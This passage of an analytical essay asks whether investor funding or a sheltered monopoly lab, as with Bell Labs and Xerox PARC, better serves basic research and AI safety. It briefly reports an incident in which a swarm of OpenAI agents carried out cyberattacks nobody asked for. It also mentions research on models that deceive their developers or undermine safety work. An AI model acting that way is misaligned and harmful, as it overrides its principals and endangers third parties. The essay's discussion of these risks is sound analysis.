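4. Outside investors need an exit, the sale or listing that turns their shares into cash, and they compare a lab with its rivals every few months. They favor work that will show in the next product.
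5. Safety work mostly benefits people outside the company, so a funder who wants a return will pay for too little of it.

If every step holds, the move from monopoly money to investors' money costs society both discoveries and safety.

### Why companies do too little basic research

The economist Richard Nelson set out the problem in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), using Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera as one example. Pasteur accidentally gave some birds a weak culture of the disease, and they fell ill but recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he changed the direction of his research to find out why. No sponsor could have planned for that result, and most companies could not have profited from it. Nelson thought companies with many kinds of products were the most likely to fund basic research,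 because some part of the business might be able to use an unexpected finding.

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why markets pay for too little research. Research is risky, and a company cannot insure itself against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Nor can it keep all the resulting knowledge to itself, since products reveal part of what went into them, employees take what they know to other companies, and patents cover only some uses. Selling the knowledge is also hard, because a buyer cannot judge it before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. Basic research is the most underfunded, because its results are used mainly in other research. A company can profit from those results only by keeping others from using them, which slows invention.

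Arrow saw one partial remedy within private business. A large corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue, can absorb the failures and act as "its own insurance company". The Bell System fits this description well because Bell Labs' research cost very little relative to the system's revenue, whereas OpenAI's research spending in 2025 exceeded its revenue.

Neither economist recommended monopoly. Arrow thought that the government, or some other body not bound by profit and loss, should pay for research. Nelson preferred universities and public laboratories because they are more willing to publish what they find. When Nelson reread both papers for *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he still agreed with most of his own but thought that he and Arrow had understated the uncertainty. Often the people doing the research had not imagined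 the path it would take, so nobody could have given the outcome a probability. This makes the case against investors somewhat stronger, because a venture fund can accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of an enormous profit but can't put a price on an outcome that nobody has thought of.

### Assured money at Bell Labs

Michael Riordan, the historian of physics who wrote the Physics Today letter on "monopoly money", had made the argument at greater length in *The End of AT&T* (2005). According to Riordan, Bell Labs spent more than $500 million on nonmilitary research and development in 1974, about 2 percent of AT&T's revenue, and Western Electric spent even more. Because managers could count on this money, they could look 10 or 20 years ahead. Morris Tanenbaum, who built the first silicon transistor at Bell Labs in 1954, recalled that the only pressure was to do work "good enough to be published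 or patented". When the physicist Steven Chu arrived in 1978, he had six months to decide what to work on, and his managers told him to settle for nothing less than starting a new field. He developed a way to cool atoms with lasers, which earned him a share of the 1997 Nobel Prize in physics.

Riordan wrote in his Physics Today letter that research had to be on topics that might improve AT&T's products and services. Mervin Kelly, who ran the laboratory in its best years, set that general aim and let good scientists decide how to pursue it. The physicist John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface of a semiconductor were keeping an amplifier his group wanted to build from working. He and Walter Brattain were then free to spend more than a year studying the physics of surfaces, which led to the transistor.

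Riordan writes that after the 1984 breakup, managers found it increasingly hard to justify research that might not affect profits within several years. Lucent, which inherited most of Bell Labs in 1996, cut research and development spending from $2.31 billion in 2002 to $1.49 billion in 2003. Lucent's stock had collapsed, however, and a monopoly in similar trouble might have made cuts too, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks.

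Riordan's history supports the claim that a monopoly can afford to wait for research to pay off, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it keeps the benefit. AT&T licensed the transistor patents for $25,000 and then gave up the rights in its 1956 antitrust settlement, and other companies made most of the money. Bell Labs could carry on because the license contract had already covered the cost of the research. Xerox depended much more on profiting from what PARC invented.

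### Odlyzko's different explanation

Andrew Odlyzko was a mathematician at Bell Labs when he wrote *The decline of unfettered research* (1995). He called research "unfettered" when scientists choose their own problems, do not have to show that these matter to their employer, and answer to other scientists for the quality of the work. One physicist who joined General Electric in 1956 asked how his boss would judge him at the end of the year. The boss said he would call the people at Bell and ask how they thought the physicist was doing.

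Odlyzko agreed that this kind of research had nearly vanished from industry, but he denied that impatient investors were enough to explain it. His counterexample was Netscape, which made an early web browser. When it went public in August 1995, the company was less than two years old and had sold less than $20 million worth of products at a loss, yet investors valued it at $2 billion. He concluded that investors would wait for profits if they could see how technical excellence would lead to a market.

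He put most of the blame on the growth of research itself. Chester Carlson invented xerography in 1937, and so few others were interested that Xerox could still patent a whole family of related techniques around the time it began selling the process in 1950. After Bell Labs invented the transistor, other laboratories needed several years to catch up. When IBM scientists announced high-temperature superconductivity in the 1980s, other groups made important discoveries within weeks. By then, even a dominant company could not expect to keep a discovery to itself for long.

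Odlyzko also thought that existing knowledge had become too profitable for companies to look far ahead. In symbols:

PV = B / (1 + r)^T

Here PV is the value today of a benefit B that arrives in T years, and r is the yearly return available elsewhere. If a company can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, $100 due in ten years is worth $61 now. If it can earn 50 percent by building products from what it already knows, the same $100 is worth $1.73. Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in early 2026 that any owner, including a monopoly, would have had a strong reason to put the next dollar into the current product.

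This makes Odlyzko hard to cite in favor of bringing the old arrangement back. In *We still need unfettered research* (1995), he called the decline a rational response by industry. He still wanted companies to keep some unfettered researchers, partly because they notice change early. Several who worked on data networks had seen the internet coming and tried to warn their managers, mostly without success. He expected taxpayers to be the only likely source of money for the rest of this research.

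### What critics say investors want

In *Let's re-create Bell Labs!*, the physicist Mark Raizen (2018) wrote that companies had become preoccupied with quarterly earnings and that venture capital firms "demand quick profits". He wanted a nonprofit foundation to pay for a new laboratory. The economics writer Noah Smith is more sympathetic to startups that do deep research, but in Noahpinion's *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs* he pointed out that their funding depends on market sentiment. A fall in technology shares can cut it off years before the research makes money.

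Critics apply the same reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives "co-opted" two companies whose founders had promised to serve the public. They note that a leading model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, which leaves little time to recover its training cost. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported in June that both companies were releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks while competing to raise capital. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026) predicted that a stock-market listing would add pressure to grow even faster.

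Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). He added that Anthropic's safety work made this harder and that he thought it did more of this work than its competitors. He had an interest in making that comparison, but less reason to exaggerate the pressure while raising money from investors.

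An exit need not make investors shortsighted, though. *R and D is a huge externality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that the price an owner gets for a company depends on its future prospects. An investor who plans to leave in five years therefore gains from research that will pay off in fifteen, if the buyer can recognize its value. Buyers can do so fairly well when a lab is making larger versions of a model that already sells, but they would struggle to value research like Pasteur's work with chickens. AcaWiki's summary of the economist Nathan Rosenberg's paper *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* mentions that small, venture-funded biotechnology companies may take on risky basic research in the hope of a very large payoff.

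It is also hard to tell how much of the hurry comes from investors and how much from competition. Fortune (2026) reported in March that competitive pressure had already affected both OpenAI and Anthropic. They have investors and close rivals, whereas Bell Labs' parent company had no serious competition for most of the lab's history. Comparing them with Bell Labs therefore cannot show which difference matters more.

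### Who benefits from safety work

The argument about safety rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball valued Anthropic at $800 billion, so its shareholders could lose the full value of their shares and still bear only 16 percent of the harm.

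Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of such an attack by q. If the attack would do damage D and the company is worth V, society gains qD on average, but the owners gain at most qV. If q is one in a thousand, the measure is worth $5 billion to society and no more than $0.8 billion to the owners. A company that cares only about its shareholders would refuse to pay $2 billion for it, even though the benefit to society would far exceed the cost. Parmy Olson thinks the companies' staffing already reflects such reasoning. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), she estimated that spending on safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money for making models more powerful.

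Owners have more reason to prevent smaller harms. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies pay for safety because they fear lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the loss of employees. It compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which became a large business once breaches grew expensive. The argument is a good one for harms that a company could survive and that a court could trace to it. It doesn't cover Ball's example, because a company can't lose more than it has.

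But this calculation does not depend on venture funds or a stock exchange. Xerox's shareholders would also have gained only qV from a measure that protected outsiders. A rich parent company might pay for somewhat more safety than a small independent lab because its size, rather than its monopoly, gives it more to lose in court. Anthropic now has more to lose too. At a value of $1.3 trillion, its shareholders would bear up to 26 percent of the damage in Ball's example.

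A regulated monopoly is a partial exception. If a state commission had accepted safety work as an expense, subscribers rather than shareholders would have paid for it. The regulator would then have made a funding decision that markets make badly. Schneier and Sanders want something similar for AI if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the market. They would turn the companies' research into national laboratories under Congress and run their data centers like public utilities, with regulated fees. Anthropic, at least, has not failed so far, and investors continue to fund it.

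### A monopoly can wait, but it need not

A monopoly's secure income lets managers fund long-term research but doesn't give them a reason to. An article in Communications of the ACM attributes Bell Labs partly to "noblesse oblige", the idea that privilege brings duties. If that is right, the laboratory depended a good deal on who ran AT&T, and another company with the same monopoly might have paid its shareholders more instead.

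Arrow found that monopoly weakens the incentive to invent, leaving aside the problem of leaking knowledge. Suppose a device costs $60 to make and customers will buy 100 − p of them at a price of p dollars. A monopolist makes the most profit, $400, by charging $80 and selling 20. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist's best price falls to $75 and its profit rises to $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it. If competing companies made the device instead, they would sell 40 at $60, and an outside inventor could charge them a royalty of $10 on each one and collect $400. The monopolist gains less because the new profit replaces one it already had and because it sells fewer devices.

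Arrow acknowledged that a monopoly may be better at keeping the benefits of an invention, which could give it the stronger incentive to invent. His monopolist sets its own price, as Xerox did. AT&T's owners had even less to gain from making service cheaper to provide, because a commission could pass the savings on to subscribers the next time it set rates.

The security that gave Bell Labs scientists time for research also let AT&T delay bringing the results to customers. According to Riordan, Kelly had the idea of electronic switching in the 1930s and engineers had working solid-state switches by 1959, but AT&T did not install its first digital switch until 1976. Bell Labs engineers described cellular telephony in 1947, yet it never became a widespread commercial service within the Bell System. AT&T had billions of dollars invested in older equipment, and no competitor forced it to replace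 that equipment early. Orville Butler, who co-wrote a history of Western Electric, replied to Riordan in Physics Today that monopolies could afford basic research partly because they could spread out the use of its results.

### What the evidence has to settle

Few economists dispute that basic research takes a long time to make money and often benefits people other than its funders. It is an open question whether investors are less patient than the managers of a dominant company. The way to answer it is to compare how long each has kept funding research that made no money. On safety, a fair test would compare OpenAI and Anthropic with AI laboratories inside rich companies, because both answer to shareholders.

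Google is the most useful comparison because it can fund AI research from what Noahpinion calls its "quasi-monopoly in search advertising" but also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google releases models as hastily as they do and spends as small a share of its budget on safety, competition is a more likely cause than investor financing. In that case, a rich parent company would not give an AI lab the protection Bell Labs had unless it also dominated AI.

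## The case that investor money is the price of doing safety work at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic justify taking investor money by arguing that researchers can make powerful AI safe only by working on the most capable models of the day, which the industry calls the frontier. Those models cost more than donors will give or governments have offered, and a rich parent company would want control of them. They conclude that investors are the remaining source of money, and an acceptable one as long as the founders limit investors' power.

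Anthropic also assumes that others will build powerful AI whatever it does. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company calling its work "a calculated bet" that it is therefore better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to less careful developers.

### What donors and governments could pay

OpenAI tried donations first. When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, it had around 100 employees and no commercial products. It had decided to scale up much faster than planned and expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. That October, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called Microsoft's $1 billion investment petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need.

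OpenAI (2024) later reported that donors had supplied $137 million in cash, about a seventh of the $1 billion pledged in 2015, and that cloud companies had added a little over $100 million in computing credits and discounts. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The cash, credits and discounts together came to about one-fortieth of that. OpenAI published these figures to justify a new corporate structure, but the gap is too wide for its choice of figures to matter much.

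The claim about governments is weaker. Anthropic observed in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Governments paid for both, so they could have afforded a frontier laboratory in 2023.

The price kept rising. Anthropic guessed in the same statement that the computation used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a lab that kept its computing constant would have a quarter of what the leaders used after one year and a thousandth after five. A single large gift could therefore get a lab to the frontier but not keep it there. Staying there costs as much as the best-funded lab can spend, so investment in one lab is part of the reason that others need investors.

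### Why not a rich parent

OpenAI had at least one chance to join a corporate parent. In early 2018 Elon Musk, then on its board, backed a proposal to attach it to Tesla, which would fund it as a "cash cow", according to emails that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI turned this down. Its founders wanted to avoid the position of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks.

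Taking investors' money lets a lab avoid having a single owner, but the argument works only if the investors can't take control themselves. In 2019 OpenAI capped their returns and put its nonprofit's board in charge. It said its obligation to its mission came first, even if investors lost some or all of their stake. The same need for capital led it to reverse its position on the terms in 2024, when it wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale it now required, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Miles Brundage, its former head of AI policy, worried that the for-profit would become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

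Anthropic limits its investors' power differently. It issued non-voting shares to its suppliers and set up a trust that elects most of the board, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But OpenAI's experience shows a general problem with the argument. The more money a lab needs, the more its investors can demand, so these limits come under the most pressure when the lab is raising the most money.

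### What the strongest models are needed for

Anthropic's *Core views* gave four reasons for working at the frontier. First, the problems that most worried the company, such as a model that deceives its developers, might arise only in systems close to human ability. Second, some safety methods work only with a capable model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and in debate, two models argue while a person judges. A weak model does these tasks too badly to test the methods. Third, researchers have to see how a method's effect changes as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone must produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that to require large models.

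Anthropic added that a paying customer's access would not be enough. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network computes internally, need the model itself, and so do people who want to retrain it. For Anthropic this meant developing its own systems.

Dario Amodei has since made the point more sharply in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he compared studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's prospectus as saying that its models also "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A lab without a strong model would then lack the fastest help with research as well as the thing to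 study. The prospectus also warns that a misaligned model could undermine safety research, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure how aligned its models are.

Some safety research does not need a frontier model. In its own statement, Anthropic planned to train small models to deceive, because they are too weak to do damage, and ruled out such experiments on models capable of serious harm. Members of its team had found understandable circuits in vision models before the company existed, and Anthropic then extended the method to small language models. Outsiders can also download the full weights of some models and examine them, though these models are usually less capable than the best ones.

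The labs can fairly reply that a result from a small model is a guess about a large one until someone checks it. This is a good argument for access to large models, but a weaker one for founding another frontier company, since outsiders could do the checking if existing companies let them. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites the objection that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority these evaluators have. If that is right, a lab that owns its models still has an advantage over outsiders, because nobody can cut off its access.

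### How a careful lab might raise standards elsewhere

Even excellent safety research at one company does little good if its competitors ignore it. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that other companies can adopt safety methods once a lab publishes them, and that responsible practices attract talented people. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe this account, and he doesn't say how many practices have spread.

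About two months after Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, its direct rival OpenAI adopted a similar practice, though no law required it. Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in September 2026, saying these outsiders would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. By mid-October Anthropic had given such access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

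The order of events fits Amodei's theory, but OpenAI had other reasons to adopt the practice. That summer, a swarm of its AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. METR had published an investigation in August, and a White House accord had recommended steps of this kind for the whole industry. Anthropic's example may have made the practice easier for OpenAI to adopt without being the reason it did so.

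It is also unclear how much the practice achieves. Amodei compares it to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

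Cause is also hard to establish in an older example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frameworks with a similar structure. Philipp Dubach's *Two Anthropics* suggests that large labs under similar regulatory pressure may simply have arrived at similar documents. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, thinks many companies did model theirs on Anthropic's, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The institute also warned that they might follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments, now that it has dropped its pledge to pause even if rivals continue.

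Anthropic also addresses regulators, and it told investors in its prospectus that it would keep lobbying for rules that could slow its growth relative to competitors. Karpf thinks Anthropic wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does, which would give it an advantage. Lansing notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024 and endorsed the much weaker SB 53, which is now law. After lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic did say that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A rule can help Anthropic and still improve safety, so self-interest does not settle whether the lobbying is useful. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence that it is.

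### Whether a careful entrant speeds up the race

A new competitor can also make everyone hurry. The trade-off has a simple form if the amount of safety work done before AI becomes dangerous, W, depends on the yearly pace of that work, s, and the number of years available, T:

W = s × T

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab raises the pace of safety work (s) by half but, by competing, shortens the time available for it (T) from ten years to six. The first change multiplies total safety work (W) by 1.5 and the second by 0.6, so the world ends up with 10 percent less safety work than if the lab had never existed. The case for founding OpenAI and Anthropic depends on how much each changed s and T, and nobody has measured either effect.

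Anthropic saw this danger early. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, releasing it only when other public models had nearly caught up. By 2026 Amodei had come to think the race to the top works best for the company in the lead. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

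OpenAI's view of competition changed even more. In 2019 it said it would merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize. In 2024 it said its own progress had led to "vibrant competition" in AI and new work on safety.

Amodei's bacteria comparison offers a partial defense. If weak models taught researchers very little, the world lost little safety work by passing through the early years quickly. An extra year would be far more valuable now that models are useful to study, and Amodei wants to slow down to gain one or two. But laws and public debate also take time, and people could have started on those without strong models. Amodei himself lists more time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

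No investor-financed lab can easily slow down alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the race as a collective-action problem in which all the labs would be better off cooperating, but each thinks it will gain by defecting. An agreement between them to hold back models might also look like a cartel restricting output, and the fear of an antitrust case could deter them even if the case would fail. The labs' argument leaves out that a monopoly can slow down alone. AT&T could delay digital switching for years without asking anyone, which was bad for telephone customers but is close to what Amodei now wants for AI.

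### Where the argument would stop

If safety research must be done at the frontier, labs have another reason to raise money each time the frontier gets more expensive. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the change gave it "the ability to keep pushing the frontier of AI". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the business will lose to its rivals unless its AI can build better AI. A month earlier, Amodei had written that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In *Anthropic*, a note on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak complains that the company never discusses incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees all gain from going faster, so a promise to resist that pressure needs a much fuller defense.

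Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. At least one such sacrifice is public. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Investors still put $65 billion into Anthropic in May. They evidently accepted a costly limit on who may use a model and for what, but a limit on how good the next model may be is harder for them to accept.

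The labs' case would be weaker if the safety methods they rely on came mostly from outsiders working with small or downloadable models. It would also be weaker if rivals copied only the cheap practices, or copied a loosened rule faster than a strict one. The third premise, that investors' power stays limited, would fail if a board wanted to hold back a model but couldn't because the company needed its next round of funding.

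In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said that AI safety might be unsolvable, in which case its job would be to prove this and raise the alarm. It also warned that such a world could look like a safe one until very powerful systems exist. A lab that followed the argument for doing safety work at the frontier could therefore keep raising money and building stronger models until shortly before it learned that it should have stopped.

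## The case that competition gets more from research than a sheltered lab

OpenAI and Anthropic defend taking investors' money as necessary, but the history of Bell Labs and PARC also offers a reason to prefer this funding. A laboratory with a secure income can leave a discovery unused, and a parent company with a profitable product may prefer that. But a laboratory that must find customers has little to sell except its discoveries. On this view, AT&T and Xerox paid for excellent research and wasted much of it, and the public gained most when other companies got the results.

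### Inventions that AT&T held back

Orville Butler argued in Physics Today that AT&T spread out the use of Bell Labs' inventions so that disruptive products would still earn an adequate return. By his figures, an average AT&T product had a life cycle of about 20 years in the 1950s. By 1996, after twelve years of competition, that had fallen to about six months, and sometimes three. The later figures are what people told Butler and his co-author, and electronics of every kind changed faster in the 1990s than in the 1950s, so competition doesn't explain the whole change.

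The answering machine is the best-documented case of AT&T suppressing an invention. Recording a call magnetically was an old idea. According to Invention and Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000), the Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen in 1898 patented a recorder that used steel wire, and sold a version of it in the United States from 1903. By 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had built an answering machine that used magnetic tape. Soon after he demonstrated it, AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic tape, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

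Executives had decided that recording devices would make Americans abandon the telephone, according to *Tim Wu looks at the rise and fall of information empires*, Harvard Law School's report of a talk by the legal scholar. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a warning that people would use the telephone much less if they thought a recorder might be connected at either end. The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives in the 1990s and concluded that senior managers at both Bell Labs and AT&T had hidden the work, according to *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an extract from Wu's book in Gizmodo.

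Magnetic tape technology came to the United States from Germany after the Second World War. American customers could buy a magnetic answering machine from 1953, but few did until the 1980s, almost 50 years after Hickman's machine. AT&T was only partly to blame for that delay, because the machines were still expensive in the 1970s.

Butler's explanation doesn't quite fit this case, because Hickman's machine would not have made AT&T's switches or cables obsolete. AT&T gave up a product that might have earned money because it feared losing revenue from calls. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) describes the same reluctance with other products. AT&T offered telephones only in black until about seventy years after Bell invented the telephone. The cell phone, another delayed Bell invention, reached Finns two years before Americans.

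A patent count from the period gives some idea of how much research AT&T wasted. In 1934 the Federal Communications Commission found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Some of the unused patents were probably worthless. Others covered work in chemistry, metals or acoustics that a telephone company had no use for but another company might have used.

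### What other companies did with Bell's patents

An antitrust settlement later tested that possibility. In 1949 the federal government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing the Bell System of shutting other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the breakup. The consent decree of January 1956 kept the system intact but required AT&T to license all its existing patents without charge and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. This released 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired patents in the country. AT&T had previously charged licensees between 1 and 6 percent of a product's net price, with lower rates for companies that licensed their own patents in return.

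Watzinger and colleagues measured what followed by counting citations. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations from other companies give a rough count of the inventions that used Bell's work. The researchers took 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit, so that the suit could not have influenced what AT&T chose to patent, and compared them with 70,180 patents from other owners. They matched each Bell patent with patents from the same year and field that had received the same number of citations up to 1949.

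The two groups attracted citations at nearly the same rate until 1954, when AT&T proposed compulsory licensing as a way to settle, and diverged after that.

| Average citations per patent per year, from other companies | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Both rates fell because patents attract fewer citations as they age. The effect of the decree is the difference between the two changes:

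−0.044 − (−0.064) = 0.020

Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year, so the extra 0.020 is a 17 percent increase, or one more citation a year for every fifty patents. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree led to about 940 more citations over six years.

The rise in citations to Bell's patents after the decree probably wasn't due to a general surge of interest in its fields in the mid-1950s. Such a surge should also have affected four companies that gained nothing from the free licenses, but Watzinger and colleagues found that these companies cited Bell's patents no more than before. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA already had an agreement to share patents with AT&T, and the decree excluded them. International Telephone and Telegraph had a similar arrangement.

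Individual inventors and companies that were both young and small increased their citations by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else, and accounted for about 70 percent of the total rise. Small companies had been at a disadvantage in bargaining with AT&T because they had few patents of their own to trade for a license.

Nearly all of the increase came from outside the telephone business, in areas like measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Rivals could now use AT&T's designs for free, but this did little good because the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

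The effects outlasted the patents. Between 1955 and 1960, in narrow fields where Bell had held at least one patent, other companies applied for about 25 percent more patents than they otherwise would have, and the gap kept growing in the 1960s. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports their estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because the method assumes that nobody would have made any of these inventions without Bell's patents.

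AT&T licensed the transistor while the lawsuit was still pending, and its managers did not want to draw attention to the company's power by charging high prices or turning applicants away. In April 1952 they invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day transistor course, which included a tour of Western Electric's transistor factory. Thirty of the companies then took a license. Citations to the transistor group's patents rose by about 52 percent, starting in 1953. They did not jump again when the license became free in 1956, so access to a license had apparently mattered more than its price. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2022), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that both the courses and the licenses helped the transistor spread.

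The size of that effect is less certain than the 17 percent, since no other patent of the period is a good match for the transistor. But Intel co-founder Gordon Moore also thought the lawsuit allowed an independent American semiconductor industry to start. He traced the growth of Silicon Valley directly to AT&T's liberal licensing and the researchers who left Bell Labs.

### Xerox's copiers and PARC's computers

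Researchers who left PARC took its computing inventions to other companies, though no court had forced Xerox to share them. In the 1970s PARC's researchers built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse, overlapping windows and a connection to other machines through Ethernet, a networking system they also invented. Xerox did not sell a computer based on this work until the Star in 1981, and it sold only about 25,000 of them. Several of the engineers went to Apple, where they worked on the Lisa and the Macintosh.

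In *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*, the business scholar Henry Chesbrough counted 35 organizations that emerged from Xerox's research centers between 1979 and 1998 to commercialize its technology. He disputes the popular story that Xerox carelessly let its best ideas go. At first Xerox mostly left the departing researchers alone, then it made arrangements case by case, and later it set up a venture fund. In the end it kept only the new companies that suited its overall strategy. Chesbrough thinks this let Xerox withdraw gracefully from businesses it considered marginal, though it gave up whatever they might later earn.

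Some of these companies, including 3Com and Adobe, prospered with money from outside venture funds. Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, left PARC and founded 3Com to sell networking equipment. John Warnock and Charles Geschke had worked at PARC on a language for describing a printed page to a printer. They left in 1982 to start Adobe because Xerox was slow to release the language. By the end of 2000, Adobe alone was worth more than Xerox on the stock market, partly because Xerox's shares had collapsed over the previous year and a half. Even so, a few modest stakes in such companies would have been valuable to Xerox by then.

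Most PARC spin-offs were less successful than Adobe. David Liddle and Charles Irby, who had worked on the Star, led a small group out of PARC in 1982 to found Metaphor Computer Systems. The company developed the Star's approach to office computing and had revenue of about $40 million by 1987. IBM bought it in 1991.

Xerox's involvement does not seem to have helped. Chesbrough found in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* that the larger Xerox's initial stake in a company, the worse the company did. He argues that a new business in an uncertain market has to experiment, while a parent company wants it to fit in with its existing products. The pattern doesn't prove that Xerox's ownership hurt the companies, because Xerox may have held larger stakes in those close to the copier business, which could have been less promising anyway. The sample of 35 companies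 is also small.

The laser printer is a case in which a sheltered lab made money for its parent company. Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox's laboratory near Rochester, wanted to use a laser to write an image directly onto a copier's drum. His managers discouraged him, so he moved to PARC in 1971 and built a working printer by modifying a Xerox copier. In 1977 Xerox began selling the 9700, which printed two pages a second. Laser printing became a business worth billions of dollars, and by most accounts it repaid Xerox's investment in PARC several times over.

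Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that Xerox saw the value of the printer more easily than that of the personal computer because its earlier success shaped what its managers looked for in later technologies. Xerox had grown by finding a way to make money from a copying technology that other leading companies had turned down. A fast laser printer went to the same large offices as a copier, contained many of the same parts, and earned more as customers printed more pages. A personal computer had to be cheap, needed other companies' software, and brought in most of its money at the time of sale.

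PARC was therefore far from a total loss to Xerox, which weakens the claim that sheltered research goes to waste. The argument for competition can rest on a weaker claim, that a parent company will be good at using discoveries that resemble its present business and poor at using the rest. An investor-financed lab starts with no established business to protect, as Xerox had with copiers. But a lab that earns tens of billions of dollars from one kind of AI model could lose that income if a discovery made such models obsolete, so it would then have a business to protect too.

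### Whether the gains came from competition or from sharing

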